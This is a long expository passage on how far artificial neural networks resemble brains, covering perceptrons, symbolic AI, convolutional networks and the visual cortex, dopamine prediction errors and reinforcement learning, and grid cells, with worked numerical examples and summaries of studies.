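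Rosenblatt (1962) described his own aims more modestly, writing that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He admitted that it was greatly simplified, and hoped it would reveal which physical conditions give rise to which psychological abilities. Inventors were free to use the results, but a perceptron that recognised shapes by a method unlike the brain's would have failed his purpose, even though they would have found it useful.

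A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can't learn "A or B, but not both" directly from A and B. Its output unit must not fire when both inputs are inactive, so its threshold, T, can't be negative. The unit must fire for A alone and for B alone, so each weight must exceed T. Since T isn't negative, the sum of the weights also exceeds T, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are active.

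Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved more general limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Three of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can handle this example, with one firing for "A and not B", another for "B and not A", and a third if either of those fires. The difficulty was in training a network to do this, because Rosenblatt's rule requires the right output for every unit, and nobody supplies it for the units in the middle. Backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s, solved this because it requires the right answers only for the network's final output.

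### Reasoning with symbols

Minsky and Papert preferred another approach, in which researchers tried to reproduce thinking without reproducing neurons. By 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. It stored statements as strings of symbols and applied rules to them. From "if p then q" and "p", for instance, it could derive "q", whatever the letters stood for. There were far too many possible derivations to try all of them, so it used rules of thumb to choose promising ones.

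Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current situation with its goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. Newell and Simon checked its steps against transcripts of students who had solved the same problems while thinking aloud. Like Rosenblatt, they were trying to build a machine that resembled people, but they wanted it to share people's methods rather than their physical structure, so its hardware didn't need anything like neurons.

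The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described this split in their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. One side used the computer to manipulate symbols that represented the world, treated problem-solving as the typical intelligent activity, and relied on logic. The other side, Rosenblatt's successors, used the computer to simulate neurons, treated learning as the typical intelligent activity, and relied on statistics.

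The Dreyfus brothers thought the symbolic approach had run into trouble with common sense. If a woman leaves her umbrella in a café and arrives home soaked, any reader can infer that she forgot it and got caught in the rain. A symbolic program needs explicit facts about rain, umbrellas and forgetting, as well as exceptions, such as the possibility that she fell in a river. It also has to find the relevant facts among all the others it stores. The brothers doubted that adding more facts would be enough, because they thought much of what people know is skill rather than a set of statements.

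They weren't confident about neural networks either. A network learns from examples, but it can generalise from any set of examples in many ways, most of which would seem bizarre to a person. They suggested that a network might need the size and initial wiring of a human brain to generalise as people do. If it learned from its own experience, it might also need human desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could get hurt.

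This is one of the strongest arguments for copying people, since it implies that even an artificial mind needs a human body. Language models are good evidence against it, because they interpret stories like the one about the umbrella without a body and with wiring quite unlike a brain's. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because these models learn from text in which people have already decided what is worth mentioning. The Dreyfuses had set aside cases in which a trainer specifies the right associations, and the people who wrote the text arguably specified some of them.

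### What current networks inherited

Today's networks still use a version of McCulloch and Pitts's weighted count, and they still learn by correcting mistakes, as the perceptron did. Some designs borrowed more from biology, such as convolutional networks, which drew on studies of the visual system. But few developers now share Rosenblatt's view that the network is primarily a model of the brain, and most would give up a biological feature if the network worked better without it.

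Neural networks run on digital computers that keep the weights in memory and move them to separate circuits for the arithmetic, much as von Neumann planned. But the chips do a huge number of multiplications at once, which he expected of brains more than of computers. His reasons for having computers work in sequence depended on components that were bulky and used a lot of power. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses up to 700 watts, or about 9 billionths of a watt per transistor. He had estimated a tenth of a watt for a transistor and a billionth of a watt for a neuron.

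Current networks also tolerate low precision. Developers often run them with 8-bit numbers, which have 256 possible values, or a little over two decimal digits of precision. This is within the range von Neumann gave for the brain, at a time when no known computer could work reliably with so little precision. Engineers adopted 8-bit numbers to save memory and power rather than to imitate neurons, so the similarity is a small case of convergence.

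Symbolic AI contributed more to the systems built around neural networks than to the networks themselves. Strong chess programs combine a trained network, which evaluates positions, with a systematic search through possible moves. A language model takes in and produces discrete symbols, and it can write out its reasoning in steps, but nobody programs the rules by which it gets from one step to the next. For an exact answer, it can write a short program for a conventional computer to run. To add 47 and 38 this way, the model uses billions of trained weights to write the instruction, and then a binary adder, like the one von Neumann drew with neurons, computes the sum.

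## Image recognition and the visual cortex

The layout of convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition programs for most of the 2010s, derives from experiments on cats. In the late 1950s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel put fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and projected patterns onto a screen. The neurons responded little to spots of light. Then one fired rapidly as they pushed a glass slide into the projector, and they eventually realised that it was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge.

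Hubel and Wiesel described two main types of cell. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. A complex cell also responds to a particular angle, but it keeps responding if the edge moves slightly. They proposed that each complex cell takes its input from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at neighbouring places. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), later modellers extended the idea to higher visual areas, with each area building more complicated responses out of simpler ones.

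Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this into a program called the Neocognitron in 1980. Its layers alternated between "S-cells", which detected a pattern in one place, and "C-cells", which responded if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells did. It learned without labels by strengthening the connections of the cells that responded most, and it could tell a few digits apart even when they appeared in a new position.

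### A small convolution

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across a picture and takes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. Suppose the filter is two pixels wide and two high, with weights of −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The picture is five pixels wide and three high, with dark pixels equal to 0 and bright ones equal to 1. Every row is 0 0 1 1 1, so there is a vertical edge after the second pixel.

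At the first stop, the filter covers four dark pixels, and the sum is 0. At the second stop, it covers dark pixels on the left and bright ones on the right, and the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 2. At the last two stops, all four pixels are bright, so the weights cancel and the sum is 0. A horizontal edge would also give 0, because the pixels on the left and right would match. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, much as a simple cell might.

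The next step, pooling, keeps only the largest number in each group of neighbouring outputs. Here the groups are pairs.

| Each row of the picture | Filter outputs | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

Moving the edge one pixel to the left changes the filter outputs but not the pooled ones, so pooling works like a complex cell. Moving it one pixel to the right also changes the pooled outputs, because the edge crosses into the next pair. One round of pooling tolerates only small shifts, so networks repeat filtering and pooling in successive layers to tolerate larger ones.

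Convolution also copies the map-like layout of the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. But each of those neurons has its own connection strengths, while a convolution reuses the same weights across the picture. The filter in the example uses the same four weights at all eight of its positions, four across and two down. Eight real neurons would need 32 separate connections, and a neuron can't copy its connection strengths to another one some distance away. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* calls this sharing of weights biologically implausible. The cortex also devotes far more neurons to the centre of gaze than to the edges, whereas a convolution treats a corner of the picture just like the middle.

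Engineers share weights because it leaves the network with much less to learn. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers. After training on about 7,300 digits, it misread 5% of about 2,000 new ones. Backpropagation was another departure from the brain, since it needs to be given the right answers and nothing in the visual cortex seems to supply them.

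AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012, used the same plan with about 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry in that year's competition. During training, many of its first-layer filters came to detect edges at various angles. The designers had copied the idea of a local filter from biology but had not specified what the filters should detect, so this part of the resemblance to the visual cortex was convergence.

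### Recognisers that predict monkey neurons

Edge detectors are a fairly obvious feature for a visual system to have, but it is harder to say what the higher visual areas should do. In monkeys and people, the ventral stream handles recognition. This chain of areas runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where activity indicates what an object is even if its position, size and angle change.

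For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at pictures. The 5,760 test pictures showed objects such as boats, chairs and faces at varying sizes and angles on randomly chosen backgrounds. Each appeared for a tenth of a second. The researchers then ran the same pictures through thousands of small convolutional networks and used encoding models to predict each site's activity from a network's output.

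These networks were not trained in the usual sense. Each had one to three layers, and 57 settings determined its design and the limits within which its filter weights were randomly chosen. Among 2,016 networks with random settings, those better at recognition also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55. Among 2,043 networks from a search for good recognisers, the correlation was 0.78. The best of these predicted IT as well as the best network from another search, which selected directly for IT prediction.

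The team then built a larger, four-layer network by selecting for recognition performance on a different set of objects and backgrounds. It did about as well as people on the test pictures. Its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below accounted for 51.7% in V4. The team used neural recordings only in the final regression. A hypothetical model given only the correct category of every picture predicted IT less well, so the network's similarity to the cortex went beyond categorizing the pictures correctly.

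Networks that recognised images well could apparently develop something like the inferior temporal (IT) cortex as a by-product, at least if their layers were already arranged like the brain's. They still left about half the variance in IT responses unexplained, though it seemed reasonable to expect that better recognisers would explain more.

According to *STSBench*, later studies found that the order of the layers matches too, with early layers predicting V1 best and later ones V4 and IT. But a network can predict V1 to V4 without that order. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, fitted networks directly to human brain scans. When they gave each area its own branch, the branches didn't form a hierarchy. The order of layers in a recognition network may therefore reflect the demands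 of recognition more than what is needed to predict the cortex.

### Whether better recognisers are still better models

Brain-Score, an online leaderboard, let researchers follow the relation as networks improved. Anyone can submit a network, and the site tests it against private data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour. An early analysis by its creators found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its ability to predict neural responses in IT, though the correlation was already weaker among the best networks.

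Networks that were more accurate at recognizing images used to be better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), but this relationship has since reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that scores for IT rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half the variance. Beyond that, the best scores fell as accuracy rose. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people on a version of ImageNet, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

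In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) had already found the same decline when they tested 135 networks on different recordings. These recordings came from two other monkeys and showed which parts of a picture made neurons respond. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, while the best-fitting units in a very accurate network responded strongly to the background. The researchers acknowledge that the data are limited, because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the electrodes were in regions selected for their response to faces, which isn't an ImageNet category. But the same trend appears in three Brain-Score datasets without that problem.

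Using the background helps a network do well on ImageNet. If most photographs of a certain fish show somebody holding it up, hands are a useful clue. Linsley's group collected the clues people use through an online game in which players marked the parts of a picture that identify the object. The networks whose clues best matched people's weren't the most accurate, and more accurate networks relied on things like background textures and even watermarks.

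The group also showed that they could fix this by penalizing networks during training for relying on different parts of a picture from the ones people had marked. Six networks trained this way predicted IT significantly better than any of the others, although they still explained only 50–60% of the variance. The penalty worked on several existing designs, so the problem probably lies more in what networks learn from than in how engineers build them.

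Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary the size of the network and the amount of data separately. They found a plateau instead of a decline. Their fitted curve for brain alignment is

score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

where C is the computing used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations, and 1 would be a perfect score. For behaviour, which they measured by whether a network confuses the same objects as people and monkeys do, the curve is 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06. A network trained with 10^20 operations would score about 0.44 for the brain and 0.47 for behaviour. With 100,000 times as much computing, the brain score would rise only to 0.47, while the behaviour score would reach 0.73. The curves may not hold that far beyond the networks they tested, and even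 if they do, perfect agreement with behaviour is a very long way off.

Schrimpf led the creation of Brain-Score and has defended such networks as models of vision. He had little reason to want a plateau, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

### A study in which size still helps

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They worked with Meta's DINOv3, which learns from photographs without labels, and compared it with recordings from people. These were functional MRI scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of four, which are less precise about place but much more precise about time. They trained eight versions, varying one factor at a time:

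- **Size.** The average correlation with the fMRI data was 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters, 0.101 for 86 million, 0.105 for 300 million and 0.107 for 1.1 billion.
- **Amount of training.** In their largest network, with 7 billion parameters, the average rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards. It got halfway to its final score in the first 2% of training.
- **Type of image.** They trained three identical networks on 10 million images each. One saw ordinary photographs, one saw satellite pictures and one saw cells under a microscope. All three came to resemble the brain more, but the one that saw ordinary photographs did best, even in V1.

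The network also came to match early visual areas of the brain first and the prefrontal cortex last. The areas it matched last tend to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood.

These results conflict with the other two studies less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Making the network 52 times larger raised the average correlation by only 0.011, and each step up in size added less than the one before. That looks much like a plateau, even if every step is statistically significant. The 7-billion-parameter network also averaged 0.09, lower than the smallest network's 0.096. These two figures come from separate analyses and may not be comparable, but they don't show that the benefit of size continues to the largest network.

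The studies also covered different brain regions. In Raugel and colleagues' data, larger networks gained mainly in higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex and much less in V1 and V2. Gokce and Schrimpf measured no region beyond IT, but they too found that higher areas gained more from scale. A scanner also averages over many thousands of neurons in each voxel, while an electrode records one or a few. A larger network could therefore predict the average better without predicting individual cells any better.

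The studies also compared different things. Linsley and colleagues ranked networks by accuracy, and the most accurate ones differ from the rest in data, design and training as well as size. The other two studies changed one factor at a time and found no decline. The most likely explanation is that size itself does little harm, and that the decline comes from whatever else developers do to gain the last few percentage points on ImageNet. None of this supports the hope that networks will keep becoming better models of the brain as they get better at recognising images.

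### Vision transformers

DINOv3 is a vision transformer, a design without convolution's built-in focus on neighbouring pixels. It cuts a picture into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats words, so the model can combine information from any of the patches from the first layer. It still processes every patch with the same weights, so it keeps some of convolution's weight sharing.

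Borrowing from the visual cortex, as Fukushima did, gave networks a head start in resembling it, but training can produce a similar resemblance without the borrowed design. Gokce and Schrimpf found that some convolutional networks match the brain fairly well before any training, whereas vision transformers, which lack that design, start lower and need much more data. With enough data, the two match the brain about equally well. In an earlier comparison, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found something similar for nine designs.

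This is fairly good evidence for convergence, but very different designs may also get the same score because the score is not sensitive enough to tell them apart. Han, Poggio and Cheung found this problem when they used networks of known design in place of the brain.

*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) gives a reason to suspect this. Besides the ventral stream, the brain has a dorsal stream, which deals more with location and movement, and a lateral one. AlexNet only recognises objects, so it ought to match the ventral stream best. But the usual regression gave correlations of 0.18 for the ventral stream, 0.18 for the lateral and 0.23 for the dorsal. Regression allows any mixture of the network's units. A stricter measure, which takes account of how the information is divided up, gave 0.19 for the ventral stream but only 0.05 for the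 lateral and 0.06 for the dorsal.

### Shape and texture

A network can also give the same answers as people for different reasons. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues tested this in a 2019 paper with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. According to the summary in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people went by shape (answering "cat" in this example) about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as the convolutional network ResNet-50 went by texture on 70–80% of trials.

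Convolution doesn't force a network to rely on texture. Geirhos's team retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, and the network then classified images by shape about 80% of the time. Scale also helps, and in 2023 a Google team reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters classified by shape on 87% of trials. Gokce and Schrimpf, using their own measure, found that behaviour can become more humanlike with scale while the match to neurons stays flat.

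*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a way to train a network to rely on shape, as people do, with far less data. Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their sight sharpens over the following years. The researchers imitated this sequence when training ResNet-50, using at most 1.5 million images and leaving the network's structure unchanged. The network came close to human levels of shape preference and beat every other network they tested, including vision transformers and models that combine vision with language.

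The test itself has drawn criticism. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people agree less about what its textures depict than about its shapes, scoring 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't recognise the elephant skin, their preference for the cat shape isn't very informative. *Visual Anagrams* also found that removing the texture from the background, without changing the networks, raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as special training did.

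*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) goes further and rejects the original claim, but it also notes that even robust networks make different mistakes from people. The size of the texture bias is therefore uncertain, and it has shrunk in recent networks. There is much better evidence that people and networks often rely on different clues, because the online game found this by a separate method.

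### The objection from psychology

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that prediction scores miss such differences. People often call deep networks the best models of human vision because they classify photographs most accurately and best predict human errors and brain activity. But these tests mostly use pictures in which many clues occur together, so they can't reveal which clue a network relies on.

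Suppose a neuron in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) fires 50 times a second for anything shaped like an elephant and 10 times a second for anything shaped like a cat. A network that detects only skin and fur could predict the neuron's firing perfectly from ordinary photographs, where animals shaped like elephants also have elephant skin. But for a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the network would predict 50 and the neuron would fire 10 times a second. One picture that separates shape from skin is therefore a better test of the network than thousands of ordinary ones. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to build models that explain experiments that change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis, instead of competing to make the best predictions.

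The journal published their article with replies from other researchers. Schrimpf and several co-authors complained that the critics offered no better model and avoided the public benchmarks used to compare models. The first complaint doesn't answer the objection, since a model can be wrong before anyone has a better one. The second is more useful, because a benchmark could include the controlled experiments. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) takes a middle position and argues that a successful model has to explain both kinds of data.

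Others defended the networks as a starting point. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) valued a general framework that researchers can extend to many phenomena, whereas psychology has tended to produce a separate model for each. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed with the diagnosis but blamed the training. They also said the problem was getting worse as networks grew. Their own penalty and the babylike training sequence are good evidence that at least some of the differences can be fixed.

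However, it isn't obvious which differences matter. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) pointed out that researchers often don't know which human functions a model should reproduce, and so can't say what would refute it. For example, if a visual illusion is a side effect of how people recognise objects, a network that isn't subject to it probably recognises them differently. But if the illusion comes from some unrelated quirk of the eye, the network's immunity is little evidence of how it recognises objects.

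Networks pass some controlled tests of their resemblance to people. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* describes one in which changing the strength of a visual signal affected the networks' confidence and accuracy in the same way as people's. It suggests that the similarity may come from the signal itself and not from a shared mechanism.

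## Reward learning, navigation and single brain cells

An encoding model can combine thousands of a network's units to predict one neuron's activity, so a good score is often hard to interpret. Researchers have also made two more specific claims of convergence: that certain brain cells signal the same quantity that some programs calculate when they learn from rewards, and that networks trained to track their position develop units like the cells animals use to navigate.

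### The temporal-difference error

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. Rewards often come late, which makes this difficult. A backgammon program finds out whether it has won only at the end of the game, and then has to work out which moves helped. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, deals with this by estimating the future reward at every moment. When the estimate changes unexpectedly, the program corrects the earlier one without waiting for the end. The correction depends on this error:

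error = reward received + (discount × new expectation) − old expectation

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable times, and juice worth 1 arrives a moment later. The discount factor is 0.9, and the program corrects an expectation by half of each error. Most moments of waiting are followed by neither the bell nor juice, so the expectation before the bell stays near zero.

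The first time, the program's expectation after the bell is 0, so the bell causes no error. The juice then causes an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the program raises its expectation after a bell to 0.5. The second time, the bell causes an error of 0 + (0.9 × 0.5) − 0 = 0.45, and the juice causes an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| | Error when the bell rings | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
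| First time | 0 | 1 |
| Second time | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| After many times | 0.9 | 0 |
| After many times, but no juice comes | 0.9 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the bell as the program learns. If the gap between them is longer, the program divides it into several moments, each with its own expectation, and the error gradually moves back through them.

### Dopamine neurons

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal this error. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the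 juice was due, more than a second after the light. This is the pattern in the table, with a light instead of a bell.

This was only partly a case of convergence, because Sutton and Barto's algorithm drew on data about how animals learn, including a finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. Neither does the algorithm, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from. But nobody had designed the algorithm to match dopamine neurons, so its resemblance to the cells was a discovery, unlike its resemblance to the animal's behaviour.

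Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes one in which researchers activated dopamine neurons in rats. This overcame an effect called blocking, so the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

### Optimistic and pessimistic predictions

The standard algorithm learns only the average reward. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a "distributional" version that learns many predictions at once, some above the average and some below. This version can at least double a program's performance. The researchers developed it to improve artificial systems, not to imitate the brain.

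It works by giving positive and negative errors different weights. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10. A predictor that gives all errors the same weight settles at the average, 5. One that counts positive errors four times as much as negative ones settles at 7.5, where the two balance:

- positive errors: 4 × (10 − 7.5) = 10
- negative errors: (7.5 − 5) + (7.5 − 0) = 10

A predictor with the opposite weights settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 is therefore lower than the optimistic predictor's estimate, higher than the pessimistic one's and equal to the neutral one's.

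In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for the same variety in dopamine neurons. They analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Neurons within a single mouse also differed in this way, and the neurons were fairly consistent from one half of the data to the other.

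A more demanding test of the theory is whether neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also need a larger reward before they respond positively. Dabney and colleagues found this correlation, which several simpler explanations failed to produce. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar results from single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex.

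This is better evidence for convergence than the original dopamine finding, because the idea came from engineering and researchers then used it to predict something new about the brain. But the samples were small, and many of those researchers worked at DeepMind and had a stake in the idea. The argument also depends on dopamine neurons signaling a prediction error.

### Learning backwards from the reward

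Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) rejected that assumption in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They think animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it.

Suppose a bell rings 100 times and juice comes 10 times, always just after a bell. Juice follows the bell 10% of the time, although a bell comes before the juice 100% of the time. An animal that remembers only the second figure can still work out the first by multiplying it by the ratio of juice rewards to bell rings (100% × 10/100 = 10%). This could be easier than predicting the future from every sight and sound, because rewards are much rarer than possible cues. On this theory, dopamine signals an event whose cause is worth learning.

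The theory reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which they thought the two theories would disagree. They measured dopamine release in a part of the mouse brain where most researchers expected to find prediction errors. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times. The first drops should have been the most surprising, so a prediction error should have started high and then fallen slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that the response didn't grow because they were learning to like sugar.

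In another test, once the mice had learned that sugar came three seconds after a tone, the researchers permanently increased the delay to nine seconds. A later reward should be worth less, so the dopamine response to the tone should have shrunk. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but the dopamine response didn't change significantly.

Defenders of temporal-difference learning replied that some of these tests rule out only simple versions of it. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues at Harvard reported an experiment in which mice learned that a smell predicted a reward and then received extra rewards at other times. Unannounced extra rewards reduced the dopamine response to the smell, but extra rewards announced by a different smell did not. The backward-looking theory predicted a reduction in both cases, because more of the rewards arrived without the first smell. A temporal-difference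 model explained both results if it also learned what to expect between trials.

### The dispute in 2026

Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which produced the 2022 paper, has since published two further challenges. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to associate a tone with sugar, leaving either one or ten minutes between trials. The mice needed about 94 trials to learn with one-minute gaps, but only about 9 with ten-minute gaps. Total training time was therefore about the same, and nine-tenths of the one-minute group's trials had apparently made no difference. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group.

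Temporal-difference learning doesn't predict this, because the modeller chooses the size of each correction. A modeller could make that size depend on the time between rewards, but the backward-looking theory already implies that dependence. Ordinary artificial networks don't behave like these mice either. Pausing a network for ten minutes between examples doesn't make it learn ten times as much from each one.

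The other challenge concerns forgetting. In the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar half the time. The researchers then stopped giving sugar after tone A until the mice stopped responding to that tone. During this time, one group heard only tone A, while another also heard tone B and got sugar after it. When sugar began to follow tone A again, the first group relearned the connection within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of those mice never relearned it. According to the backward-looking theory, each reward that came without tone A had weakened the memory that tone A comes before rewards.

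A more elaborate prediction-error model can explain this too. The first group might have concluded that circumstances had changed and kept the old memory for later, while the continuing rewards after tone B led the second group to overwrite it. To test this, the researchers trained a third group to stop responding to tone A first, and gave them sugar after tone B only in later sessions. These mice should have stored the old memory by then, but they too relearned tone A slowly. This result is hard to reconcile with Qian's finding that signalled extra rewards leave the response to a cue intact, but the two don't strictly conflict, because Qian's mice were still getting rewards after the first smell.

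Researchers still disagree about which account is right. Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but point out that many dopamine neurons don't follow the pattern and that the classical model fails in more complicated tasks. For example, dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The model can explain this if researchers change how it values nearness to the goal. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* rejects both sides' emphasis and argues that what matters is how much information a cue gives the animal about the timing of rewards.

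In simple tasks, dopamine neurons clearly behave much like the temporal-difference error, but this does not establish that brains and machines converged on the same method of learning, because a different method can produce the same behaviour. Each change that reconciles the temporal-difference theory with the new evidence against it also makes the brain's method less like the one Sutton and Barto developed for machines. That evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, so independent replication would be valuable.

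### Language models without a value estimate

Some methods for training language models have moved away from temporal-difference learning. OpenAI's early chat models learned with proximal policy optimisation, which trains a second network to estimate future reward. Temporal-difference errors in that estimate indicate which parts of an answer helped. But the second network is often about as large as the language model, so training it takes a lot of memory and computation.

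Group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer out of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The right answer gets a score of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program then scales these scores by how much the rewards vary.

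This still compares a reward with an expectation. If all four answers are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, much as a rat learns nothing from food it fully expected. But in the basic version, every word in an answer gets the same score, so a mistaken step in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The program no longer tracks how the expected reward changes from one moment to the next, which was the basis of the comparison with dopamine.

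The method is common among openly published models. DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1, and Alibaba and Mistral reported using versions of it in 2025. But researchers at ByteDance published an alternative that year that kept the learned value estimate, and they claimed better results. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about their current training to show which approach they use, so outsiders can't tell how common the method is among the leading models.

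Developers can use this method because software can attempt the same question many times from the same starting point. A monkey can't go back to the moment before the light came on and try other responses, so it needs a stored expectation more than software does.

### Grid cells

The second claim concerns grid cells, which researchers in Norway reported in 2005. These cells are in the entorhinal cortex, a region that helps animals navigate. A grid cell fires in many places, whereas a "place cell" in the nearby hippocampus often fires in only one. As a rat wanders around a room, the spots where a particular grid cell fires form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor.

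Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module share a pattern, shifted by different amounts, while other modules have wider or narrower patterns. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain how this arrangement could help with path integration, which means working out one's position by adding up one's movements.

Suppose an animal walks along a corridor. One module has three cells, numbered 0 to 2, that take turns firing at each metre, and another has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, that do the same. At 7 metres, cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second are active. After one more metre, each module moves on to its next cell, so cells 2 and 0 together represent 8 metres. The seven cells can distinguish 12 positions, and adding a module of five cells raises the total to 60 positions with 12 cells. With one place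 cell per position, the animal would need 60 cells.

The rule for taking a step is also the same everywhere. If each cell instead fired at an arbitrary set of places, the animal would need to learn separately what a step does from each position. Experiments support the connection with path integration. In one, removing a type of receptor from the region disrupted the grid cells but left other location-sensitive cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

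### Networks with grid-like units

In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks had developed something similar. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to work out a simulated animal's position from its movements. The networks were recurrent, meaning each unit's activity feeds back into the network at the next moment, so they could keep track of the animal's position. Some units fired at locations that formed a grid, others in bands or near walls. The grids were often square, whereas those in rats are triangular.

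Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on a similar task and used it in a program that navigated virtual mazes. They also reported grid-like units. According to Dorrell and Whittington, other researchers later questioned how grid-like these units were, because smoothed random noise scored about as well on the usual measure.

These results looked like strong evidence of convergence. The networks had formed grids without being programmed to, so it seemed that any good system for tracking position might develop them.

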